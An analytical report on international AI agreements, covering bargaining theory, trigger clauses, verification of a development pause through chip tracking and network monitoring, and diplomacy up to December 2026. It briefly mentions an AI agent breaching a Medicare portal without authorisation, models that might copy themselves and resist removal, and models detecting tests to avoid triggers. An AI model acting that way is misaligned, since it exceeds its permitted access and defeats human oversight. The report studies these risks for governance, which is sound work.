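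Governments could try to agree on terms before they agree on limits. In 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Chinese state research institute, proposed shared terms for AI risks in place of fixed red lines, which are results that no developer may allow. As an example of a red line, Amadori and colleagues quote a 2024 statement from a meeting in Beijing, which says that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.

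Governments could disagree about when a model has crossed that red line, even though it sounds clear. One might say it has when the model saves a trained chemist a week of reading, while another might wait until a beginner could build a weapon. Shared terms could expose this difference early. They would also make warnings more useful. When OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, one country could have called it a routine intrusion and another a loss of control, and the two might have sent the report to different offices.

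But two governments can agree on the definition of a dangerous model and both still build one, so a government that wants to keep racing may prefer to discuss vocabulary. Unlike definitions, red lines specify in advance what developers mustn't do. CICIR's approach therefore looks more useful for exchanging information than for agreeing on a pace, though governments would probably need common terms before they could enforce a red line.

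### Does it help that nobody knows who will win?

Uncertainty might make an agreement easier to reach, because a government that doesn't know whether it will lead or follow has a reason to want terms that are fair to both. Similarly, a person cutting a cake has a reason to cut it evenly if they don't know which piece they will get.

Suppose that without an agreement, the country that leads in AI gets 90 and the other gets 10. An agreement to share the gains and avoid some accidents would give the leader 70 and the follower 40. If each country thinks it has an even chance of leading, it expects 55 with the agreement and 50 without it, so both sign. A country signs if it thinks its chance of leading is 60% or less.

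Now suppose both agree that one country has an 80% chance of leading. That country expects 64 with the agreement and 74 without it, so it refuses. The other expects to gain 20 from the agreement, so it could pay the first country between 10 and 20, and both would be better off.

A payment wouldn't work if each country believed it had a 65% chance of leading. They can't both be right, but each would expect to lose 2.5 by signing, so neither would pay the other to sign. Both would accept an agreement that gave the leader 85 and the follower 25, because each expects to lead. Overconfidence can therefore push countries towards less fair terms, which may be harder to enforce, based on Fearon's model.

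The argument for fair terms under uncertainty therefore depends on governments sharing the uncertainty. Uncertainty about spillovers works in a similar way. Hefeker and Neugart (2019), in *Policy Coordination under Model Disagreement and Uncertainty*, find that this uncertainty can lead countries to cooperate even when they disagree about the model, and that the more they disagree, the more uncertainty it takes. Yet the IMF's *International Policy Coordination* (2013) reports that uncertainty and disagreement about spillovers make coordination harder to negotiate and sustain. Uncertainty probably helps coordination if governments admit it, but makes coordination harder if each government assumes whatever suits its own position.

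Results from climate research are similarly mixed. *The benefits of international cooperation under climate uncertainty* finds that as uncertainty grows, cooperation becomes more valuable, but unequal countries need larger transfers to keep it stable.

The uncertainty also doesn't last. Once one country is clearly ahead, it has to give up 20 to keep an agreement it signed when it expected to gain. Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested waiting to offer China a deal until it is clear that the United States will win. By then the American government would know which share it was getting, and China would have little reason to expect a fair one.

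### What review clauses can repair

A review clause requires members to reconsider an agreement after a set time. This lowers the stakes of the first negotiation, because the loser gets another chance. Fearon finds that states settle sooner when they expect the gains from cooperation to be shorter-lived.

In his example with a 10% discount rate, suppose the terms last five years and the states then bargain again from the start. The better terms are now worth about 4 instead of 10, and the average delay falls from a year to just under five months. But the states face that delay every time the agreement expires. Over four rounds, which take a little under 22 years, they would spend about 19 months without an agreement, compared with 12 if they had settled the terms once.

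Countries could avoid these gaps by keeping the old terms until they agree on new ones. But the country that did well in the first negotiation would then have a strong reason to stall the next one. Since everyone could foresee this, the first negotiation would be almost as hard as if the terms were permanent.

Reviews can also correct mistakes. *Model Uncertainty, Learning, and the Gains from Coordination*, a 1988 IMF working paper, finds that active policy can do great harm if governments believe the wrong model and never learn. When they learn from results, coordinated policy does better than the alternatives. Governments could learn this way from rules on AI in hiring or customer service, where they can watch what happens and adjust. Reviews offer much less hope of correcting a loss of control over superintelligence, because nobody may be able to hold one afterwards.

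Governments can also use a review to weaken rules together, as in Rogoff's case. Companies bound by the rules will have reason to press for that at every review.

### Triggers as a bet on the facts

A trigger is a condition that brings an obligation into force. In Scholefield and colleagues' proposed treaty, for example, a finding of unacceptable risk is a trigger. Triggers can help governments that disagree about the future sign the same treaty, because they can agree on what to do if a condition is met without agreeing on whether it will be.

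Suppose a worried government thinks there is a 60% chance that models will soon be able to copy themselves and resist removal, and a sceptical one puts the chance at 5%. A pause would cost the sceptical government 100. It would be worth 80 to the worried government if the danger appeared, and nothing otherwise. The worried government therefore values an immediate pause at only 48, which is less than the 100 the sceptical government would need in return. But if the pause begins only when a model passes an agreed test for this ability, the sceptical government expects it to cost 5. Any payment between 5 and 48 would then make a treaty attractive to both.

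The bargain works because the two governments disagree, and few tools other than triggers benefit from conflicting beliefs. But the warning sign has to appear before the harm, and both sides have to agree that it has appeared. If models can detect tests, a dangerous one might never set off the trigger.

A government can still break its promise to pause even when nobody disputes that the trigger has been met. When a model passes the test, keeping a promise that the sceptical government valued at 5 will mean losing 100. The government might change its mind about the danger and pause, or it might decide that a model this capable is too valuable to give up.

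### What shared science can repair

Governments could also address the disagreement itself. Frankel and Rockett suggest that officials at OECD and G7 meetings might do better to debate their views of the world rather than only the policies they want from each other. *International Policy Cooperation and Model Uncertainty* describes a related approach, in which governments choose a model and their policies together, and reports that coordination then succeeds more often.

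A shared assessment, such as one from the UN's scientific panel on AI, could narrow honest disagreement about how capable models are or how often safeguards fail. It would be most useful where researchers can run a test and publish the result. It can't settle how much economic growth a government should give up for a smaller risk of catastrophe, because that depends on what its people value. So governments that agreed on every fact could still hold out for different terms.

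Some governments will also have reasons to withhold what they know. Fearon cites work by James Morrow on how disputes over the division of gains can stop states from pooling information that would help them all. A government that expects an assessment to justify limits on its own developers may play down what their models can do, while its rival plays up the risks from those models. A good assessment could also make bargaining harder. If the panel reported that one country was two years ahead, that country would know which side of the agreement it would be on and might hold out for terms that favor the leader.

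## Whether breaches can be found in time

When two governments have agreed on a pace for AI, each needs to detect the other's breaches early enough to respond. The response window is the time a country has to act on a rival's secret breach before it gives the rival a decisive lead. If the rival needs eight months to build that lead and inspectors usually take a year to notice a breach, their report will usually come too late.

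### What inspectors would have to watch

An agreement on pace limits how capable AI systems become. Inspectors can't see capability by visiting a building, so they have to monitor the chips, data centres, training runs and research that produce it.

Most proposals start with chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives the main reasons. Developers can't build frontier AI without huge amounts of compute, the amount they use for training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and large clusters of chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers two ways to track the chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. These inspections could start immediately, but only where the host country allows them. Alternatively,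 the chips could report their own location, which would take fewer visits but require more trust in the chips.

Neither method finds undeclared chips. A country that expects a treaty could buy chips through front companies and store them before the first count. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the burden of proving a negative among the main challenges. A country that shows inspectors all its data centres still can't prove that it has no others.

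The largest data centres use as much electricity as a power plant produces, so they are hard to hide. A country could instead spread its chips over many ordinary buildings, which would make training slower but much harder to spot. A breach could also happen inside a declared data centre, because chips used to answer customers' questions can also train a new model.

Inspectors need to know whether AI chips are training a model or answering users' questions. Training a large model usually requires chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does, so limiting the connections between groups of chips could block training and still allow ordinary use. But developers may find training methods that need less communication. Some training also consists largely of having a model answer questions and grading the answers, which looks a lot like serving customers.

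Research is the hardest to check because better methods reduce the compute that a given capability requires. If they halve it every year, a training run that needs 32,000 chips at the start of a five-year pause would need only 1,000 at the end. As governments lowered the limit on compute to keep up, inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller groups of chips.

Inspectors could also keep track of researchers. *Article IX* of a draft treaty against superintelligence cites a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge amount of compute to develop a frontier model. Inspectors could interview that many people regularly. But the number is one executive's guess, and an important idea might come from someone outside that group.

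### How much detection is enough

Inspectors don't have to catch every breach, as long as cheating is a bad bet. Suppose a country gains 7 if its secret breach succeeds and loses 3 if the other side discovers it in time. If the chance of discovery is *p*, cheating is worth

7(1 − *p*) − 3*p* = 7 − 10*p*

on average. Cheating stops paying when *p* reaches 70%.

The shorter the response window, the harder inspectors have to work to have a 70% chance of finding a breach in time. If they have the same chance *d* of finding it each month, their chance of finding it within *n* months is 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ. To reach 70%, *d* has to be about 9.5% with a 12-month window, 18% with a six-month window and 33% with a three-month window.

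Time spent deciding what to do comes out of the same window. If a government needs two months to confirm a report and act on it, inspectors have only four months of a six-month window left, and the monthly chance of detecting a breach has to rise from 18% to 26%. Such a delay is plausible, as the slow handling of the Medicare breach showed.

A heavier penalty can replace some of the inspection. If a discovered breach loses the cheating country 7 instead of 3, a 50% chance of discovery over a year is enough, or about 5.6% a month. But that country has to believe that the other side would impose the penalty.

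The formula slightly overstates the chance of finding a breach because it assumes that each month's chance is independent of the last. If inspectors miss a laboratory in January because it is under a mountain, they will probably miss it in February for the same reason. Using several unrelated methods therefore helps more than repeating the same one.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

The window is fixed in the example, but Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that it gets shorter during a pause even if both countries obey the rules perfectly.

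Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to learn from it.

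In a simplified version with constant research speed, the follower starts 100 points behind and at first closes the gap by 16.7 points a month, 13.3 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. When 50 points remain, diffusion supplies only 6.6, so the follower gains 10 a month. The first 50 points take a little under four months and the last 50 a little over eight. A six-month lead therefore gives the leader about 12 months before the follower catches up.

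If both countries pause, the gap between their best AI systems stays the same, but a follower that cheats can close it faster the longer the pause has lasted. The model assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, since a pause on research doesn't stop companies from buying chips to serve their customers. Quadrupling the compute used for research doubles its speed in the model, so a country's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause does its own research twice as fast as one that cheats on the first day. It catches up in 8.6 months instead of 12, and one that starts after two years needs only 5.7. Comparing only the two countries' published AI systems would not reveal this change.

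Gan then asks whether both governments would pay for enough monitoring. In the main example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If one country catches the other cheating in time, it restarts its programme and both get 1. Cheating therefore risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7, and a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter it. If the other country has 12 months to discover the cheating, that is about 3% a month.

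Deterrence at this level is rather weak. A government that cheated would succeed 68% of the time, and inspectors would take 31 months on average to find the breach. More inspection would help, but each country gains only 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. Spending 1.5 at the start of the pause gives a 49% chance of finding a breach within the window, so a government that insisted on a 90% chance would have no agreement worth signing.

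As the window shrinks, the cost of deterring a breach rises until it exceeds the gain.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Within the limit of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches the limit when the window is 6.89 months long, at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both governments would rather race than pay for inspections.

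Several changes move the date:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country takes one month to restart after a discovery | 14.8 |
| A country takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
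| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research makes a catastrophe less likely while the agreement lasts, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and both countries will give up more to prevent it.

### How far to trust the dates

These dates depend on numbers that Gan assumed. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values the paper gives to survival and strategic control. The 12-month catch-up time is also an input, taken from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. Gan fitted the strength of diffusion to match it.

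Whether the agreement holds depends heavily on the assumed danger. In the main example, the chance of catastrophe is 10% under the agreement and 40% in a race. The figures in Gan's simulation of AI development are far more extreme, at 2.3% for a three-year pause and 80% for a race. If governments believed those figures, the leader wouldn't restart its programme after discovering a breach, because racing would be too dangerous. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only once safety research has made a race less deadly, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the danger is much milder, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost at once.

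Similar rivals also have less time. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and the agreement can't start at the assumed monitoring cost but can at half that cost. Two countries that are exactly level need a different test, since any secret progress puts whichever one cheats ahead. No agreement holds between them if a lead worth six months of full-speed progress is decisive, but if it takes a 12-month lead to be decisive, the agreement can last until month 12.4.

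The model treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat, which may be too pessimistic. In one simulation, the follower passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced stage first. In that case, overtaking is harmful only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example in a war.

In another respect, the model is too generous, because it assumes that every finding is true and public. Real inspectors make mistakes. If a monthly check wrongly flags one honest data centre in 1,000, and inspectors check 200, there will be a false alarm about every five months. The agreement would soon collapse if a government restarted its programme after each one, but a government that learned to ignore alarms might miss a real breach.

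The finding that the response window shrinks is more robust than the specific dates. For every assumed level of rival strength that leaves a country some time to respond, the window is shorter after two years than at the start. But this depends on compute growing throughout the pause, so a treaty that also limited the supply of chips could slow the shrinking.

### Could a five-year pause hold?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026, proposes a much longer pause. Its central recommendation is to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Without the delay, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in the scenario. The group calls the scenario Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

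According to Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They let AI progress under joint supervision until it matches top human experts in 2035, then pause frontier development until 2040. Each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

Judged by Gan's main example, a 60-month pause is far too long, because the agreement could hold for less than a third of that time, or about 42% of it with matched safety research. Gan's assumption of a three-year pause limits the figure for cheaper monitoring to 31.8 months, because after that month the scheduled restart would come before a cheat could catch up. Over five years, the same formulas give roughly month 37. For the agreement to last nearly to the end, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes.

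But Plan A differs from Gan's example in two ways, which have opposite effects on whether a breach could be found in time. The two countries would be close to equal by 2035, because they would have raised the limit on capabilities together, and near-equals have less time to respond. But a secret project couldn't use most of the new compute. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, explains that inspectors would follow new chips from the few factories that make them to audited sites, and would trace older chips through sales records. The Plan A project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips.

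The remaining 1.5% isn't negligible. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research is no faster than 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, yet it catches up within a year, largely through diffusion. But that follower's compute keeps doubling, while a project that hid its chips in 2029 would have trouble getting more. Without that growth, Gan's reason for the window to shrink would no longer apply. According to the essay, a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

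A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that China could secretly keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute if it started a year before the deal. This estimate calls for caution because it assumes competent American enforcement and is an 80% range, which leaves a one in five chance that the answer lies outside it. *Additional research for Plan A* also says that team members had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain quite uncertain. Better algorithms would make the hidden chips more useful. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, then after five years 1.5% of the original chips could do what 48% of them could do at the start.

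Plan A tries to prevent this by restricting progress in algorithms and making AI more capable mainly through more compute, on the grounds that algorithms, unlike chips, leak to hidden projects. Tom Davidson, a critic cited in the post, calls the extra compute "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, both countries could quickly turn their audited data centres to the research it had banned. So a country that builds more chips is safer from a hidden project but has less time to respond to an open breach. Limiting chips instead would reverse that trade-off, and the post describes a version of the plan that does this as easier to enforce.

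The contributor's essay takes seriously the possibility that an agreement could collapse. The START treaties between the United States and Russia limited nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Because of this risk, Plan A sets a date for finishing its safety research instead of asking for a permanent ban.

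On this evidence, a five-year pause could hold only if inspectors accounted for nearly all chips from the start and research outside the audited sites stayed slow. Starting early would help inspectors account for the chips. According to the same post, hidden projects become much more worrying if the deal begins when AI systems are already speeding up AI research.

### What inspections give away

A government may refuse inspections even if they cost nothing, because what they reveal can help its rival. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare for this reason. According to Gan's account of their work, the transparency needed to show compliance can threaten a country's own security. For example, inspections thorough enough to confirm that a country has only 100 missiles may also reveal where those missiles are, which would help an enemy target them.

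Nuclear inspectors found a way around part of this problem. Under START, American and Russian inspectors had to check how many warheads a missile carried, but a close look at a warhead might have revealed how it was built. The host country could therefore cover the warheads, and inspectors counted the shapes underneath. This worked because the treaty limited the number of warheads, which inspectors could check without seeing the secret design.

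Counting AI chips works in much the same way, since a rival learns little about a model from the number of chips in a hall. Checking a training run is harder, because inspectors may need to see a company's code, its data or the model itself to be sure that it isn't training a forbidden model, and a rival would like to copy all of these. An inspector who goes home with a better training method also speeds up diffusion, which in Gan's model shortens the response window. A complete list of data centres would also be useful to anyone planning to sabotage them.

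Gan leaves out the security that countries lose through inspections, since the model's monitoring cost covers only resources such as staff and equipment. If each country lost 0.3 in security to inspections, only 1.2 of its gain from cooperation would be left to cover monitoring. The last month of the main example would then fall from 18.9 to about 12. If the loss were greater than about 0.64, the agreement couldn't start at all.

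Engineers have proposed something similar to the START covers, but for data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes devices that record the traffic on a data centre's network. The inspecting country receives only a hash of each record, a short code that doesn't reveal the record's contents but would no longer match if anyone changed them. Later, the inspecting country picks some records at random. The host country puts them into a sealed computer with no outside connection, which repeats the calculation and reports whether it matches what the company declared.

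Random checks like these can be small. If 1% of the records come from forbidden work, checking 300 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the checks only work if the device records everything, and a hidden cable that bypasses it would leave no record.

### What exists and what is still a design

Counting chips and installing cameras require no new technology and could begin within months of an agreement if governments let inspectors in. However, inspectors would learn very little from these measures about what the chips are doing.

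*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which limits on AI chips' connections distinguished training from ordinary use. In 2026 a group called Amodo built a prototype that applies such limits to trays of chips. These results show that the principle works, but not yet that it would work against a government that had years to find a way around it.

Devices that copy network traffic are at an earlier stage, and nobody has installed them for a treaty. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya judges them likely to be viable for existing data centres. Monitoring traffic in and out of the building would cost an estimated 0.01% or less of the data centre's price, or under $1 million for a $10 billion data centre. Monitoring traffic between its chips would cost an estimated 0.2% to 1.5%, or $20 million to $150 million, and would probably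 require random sampling because there is too much data to record in full. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) builds on the same approach, monitoring the network instead of modifying each chip.

The most ambitious proposal is to build inspection into the hardware. In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a small security processor that would sit with each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. It could prove to other countries what the chip had done, or stop the chip from breaking an agreed rule. Because the processor would report only what the treaty required, it might also ease the conflict between transparency and security.

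Rival countries would have to trust the processor, but each might suspect the other of hiding a back door in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors, one from each side, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. The countries could also put one protective case inside another, with each country building one. Existing commercial security chips offer a starting point, but most were designed to resist much weaker attackers than a foreign intelligence agency.

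Factories would also need supervision. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in 1,000 finished devices very thoroughly. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance would be about 10%. The testing is reasonably good at preventing secret training runs, which would need many altered devices. It is much worse at preventing theft, because a single altered device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system.

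Hardware guarantees would also take time to spread, since most would arrive in new chips. If compute doubles every six months and every new chip has the processor, protected chips would provide 75% of total compute after one year, 94% after two and 98% after three. The remaining 2% would still be larger than the share that Plan A warns a country could hide. Governments would have to register those older chips, keep them under guard or destroy them.

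Nobody has a firm date for when these verification systems will be ready. Aarne and Petrie expect that a basic version of their system could grow fairly quickly and that a high level of assurance would take longer, but they don't say how long. *Introducing Plan A* puts the monitoring technology for data centres one to two years away. That estimate comes from a supporter, who has recommended grants to organisations building the technology, and it doesn't include the time suspicious governments would need to test the technology and install it everywhere. IFP, an American think tank, still lists hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre among the things the United States should build. The field is also tiny. About 40 people attended a workshop on verifying AI treaties that Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes as the first of its kind.

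Governments could start a pause with chip counts and cameras and add better tools as they became available. In Gan's main example, the tools would have to improve quickly, because by the end of the second year inspectors would need to be about twice as likely to find a breach in any given month as at the start.

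## What governments have agreed about AI so far

By early December 2026, governments had mostly agreed to talk about AI and share information. Some had also accepted common rules, mainly to protect human rights. The United States and China had not agreed on a pace for AI development and had no joint programme to build advanced systems. No government had agreed to let foreign inspectors into its AI data centres to count chips, and they can't count them without that access.

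### Summits since Bletchley

Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, declared there that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and that they should cooperate to prevent it. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, AI companies voluntarily committed to explain publicly how they would assess and limit severe risks.

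At the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, 58 countries, including China, France and India, called for "open," "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United States and the United Kingdom didn't sign the statement. An article published by eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade, acknowledges that the statement was more modest than the earlier declarations, but calls the summit a success because it moved the debate from AI safety towards innovation and the public good.

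The fourth summit, held in New Delhi in 2026, produced another declaration. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) see growing international engagement in both Paris and New Delhi in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. This engagement has some value because governments that have never discussed AI together are unlikely to sign a treaty on it. But Barrett's warning about counting signatures applies here too, since almost any government can sign a declaration that doesn't require it to change what it does.

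### A binding treaty on human rights

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, wrote a treaty called the Framework Convention on AI. Countries that ratify it must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also give people a way to challenge serious harm, set up domestic oversight, and report to one another on what they have done. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed the convention when it opened for signature in September 2024. It enters into force only after at least five parties, including three Council of Europe members, ratify it.

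The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them, so it would cover an AI system that decides welfare claims. Each country chooses how to address the risks from other companies' AI. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and it lets countries exempt activities that protect national security. It also excludes most systems still in research and development, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. An unreleased agent that broke into a foreign government's website would be a borderline case. The convention has more legal force than any of the summit declarations, but it was not designed for the dangers that lead people to call for a pause.

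### The United Nations and the G7

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In a Brookings Institution briefing, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describe it as the first international forum on AI to bring every UN member state together with companies, researchers and civil society. The dialogue can't make rules, and its current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

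The UN's scientific panel on AI, which has 40 members from every UN region, presented its first report in Geneva. The panel warns that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. Its co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. That choice makes the panel more useful to governments that disagree about the facts. It also leaves governments to decide how much evidence they need before acting, which is harder when clear evidence may come too late.

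In the more than 1,500 written submissions sent in before the dialogue, only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A minister in a country with few data centres may well worry more about getting AI than about controlling it. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, addressed both concerns by calling for a global governance system, controls on autonomous weapons, and guaranteed access to AI for developing countries. The United States sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

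In June, G7 leaders invited executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to a working lunch at their summit in Évian, France. The leaders discussed supply chains and sharing information about incidents, but the most specific AI commitments that Tanner and colleagues list concern children, such as chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age. In May, officials had updated the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's scheme for companies to report how they manage AI risks, but the leaders didn't mention it in their texts.

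### Two rival clubs

China and the United States are each building a group of partners. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. China presents itself as a partner that helps countries build their own AI capability. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which experts noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed. The experts thought the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments, and that China had done more for other countries by releasing open models.

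The American group, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. After a summit in June, it had 24 signatories, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands. Its first practical project is a pilot with Panama's ports and customs authorities to verify and speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals. A system like this could help inspectors track chips around the world, but it would not cover China's own production.

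Both groups mainly offer their members access to technology and supplies. Countries have little reason to back out of an agreement that gives them these benefits, so the groups can grow without solving the problem of enforcement. They may also make it harder for the two leaders to reach an agreement, because a country that depends on one of them for chips or models will hesitate to support the other's proposals. Many Pax Silica members were already asking for reassurance about access to American frontier models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

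### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, but the talks stalled. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the two countries needed to promote AI's development and improve its governance for the good of the international community. Two days earlier, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) had presented the visit mainly as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry.

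MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommended modest talks in which the two governments would exchange technical practices on cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, but not negotiate over chips or open models. They also recommended that each delegation pair senior officials with technical experts, partly because of what went wrong in Geneva. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) identified a more basic difficulty. Neither government had an institution with both the ability to test models and authority over national security, so an official with the power to make a promise might not understand the test that the promise depended on.

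In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned US-China meeting as the two countries' first AI dialogue under the Trump administration. After Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

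The two governments used different names for the talks. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and it named the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. China's statement called them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The difference may be harmless, because both names seem to cover AI in general, but it would matter if one government thought the channel was only for the most advanced systems and the other expected to hear about any AI agent that misbehaved.

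### What the incident channel would carry

The governments still need to decide which incidents to report. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, asked several specialists what they expected. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger for a report was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent entered a Chinese health agency's website and did no more damage than OpenAI's agent did at Medicare, the US government would have to report it under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's.

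Governments also can't use the channel to share news that companies haven't given them. A faster line between governments could have saved nine days at most after the Medicare breach, because OpenAI took so long to tell Australia. Triolo says both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States had instead chosen a mostly voluntary approach at the federal level. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order from June under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Washington could therefore promise China prompt warnings while still relying on companies to report incidents voluntarily.

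### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later spoke only of "major" military operations.

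These versions differ greatly. An AI-controlled drone that fires at a single truck has made a military decision, but few people would call that a major operation. The broad version would restrict weapons that armies may already want to use, while the narrow one might restrict almost nothing that either army plans to do. Neither version specifies what the human has to do. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour from a list is involved, but has only 18 seconds to consider each one.

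Neither country could easily check that the other was keeping the promise, because a missile launched by a person looks the same from outside as one launched by software. For now, both governments may prefer to keep their own commanders in charge, in which case they would do so even without an agreement. But if AI can react so much faster than people that waiting for a human loses battles, both will be tempted to cheat, and they would face a prisoner's dilemma.

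On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He saw no conflict between that competition and the understanding on military AI.

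Export controls let one country slow another without its agreement. If they work, they lengthen the American lead and may give the United States more time to act on safety. But the United States can't offer chips in return for restraint while it is restricting them, unless it is willing to relax the rules later. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which would be harder for inspectors to trace through foreign sales records.

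### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives, researchers and campaigners, some by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that Bessent took part for the United States. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI safety and security, a declaration that governments and companies signed.

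Official copies of the Paris declaration on AI safety and security list different signatories. The Dutch copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Canadian copy, Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the declaration is open to new endorsements and the list is being updated. This probably accounts for most of the difference. Neither copy includes the United States, China, Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

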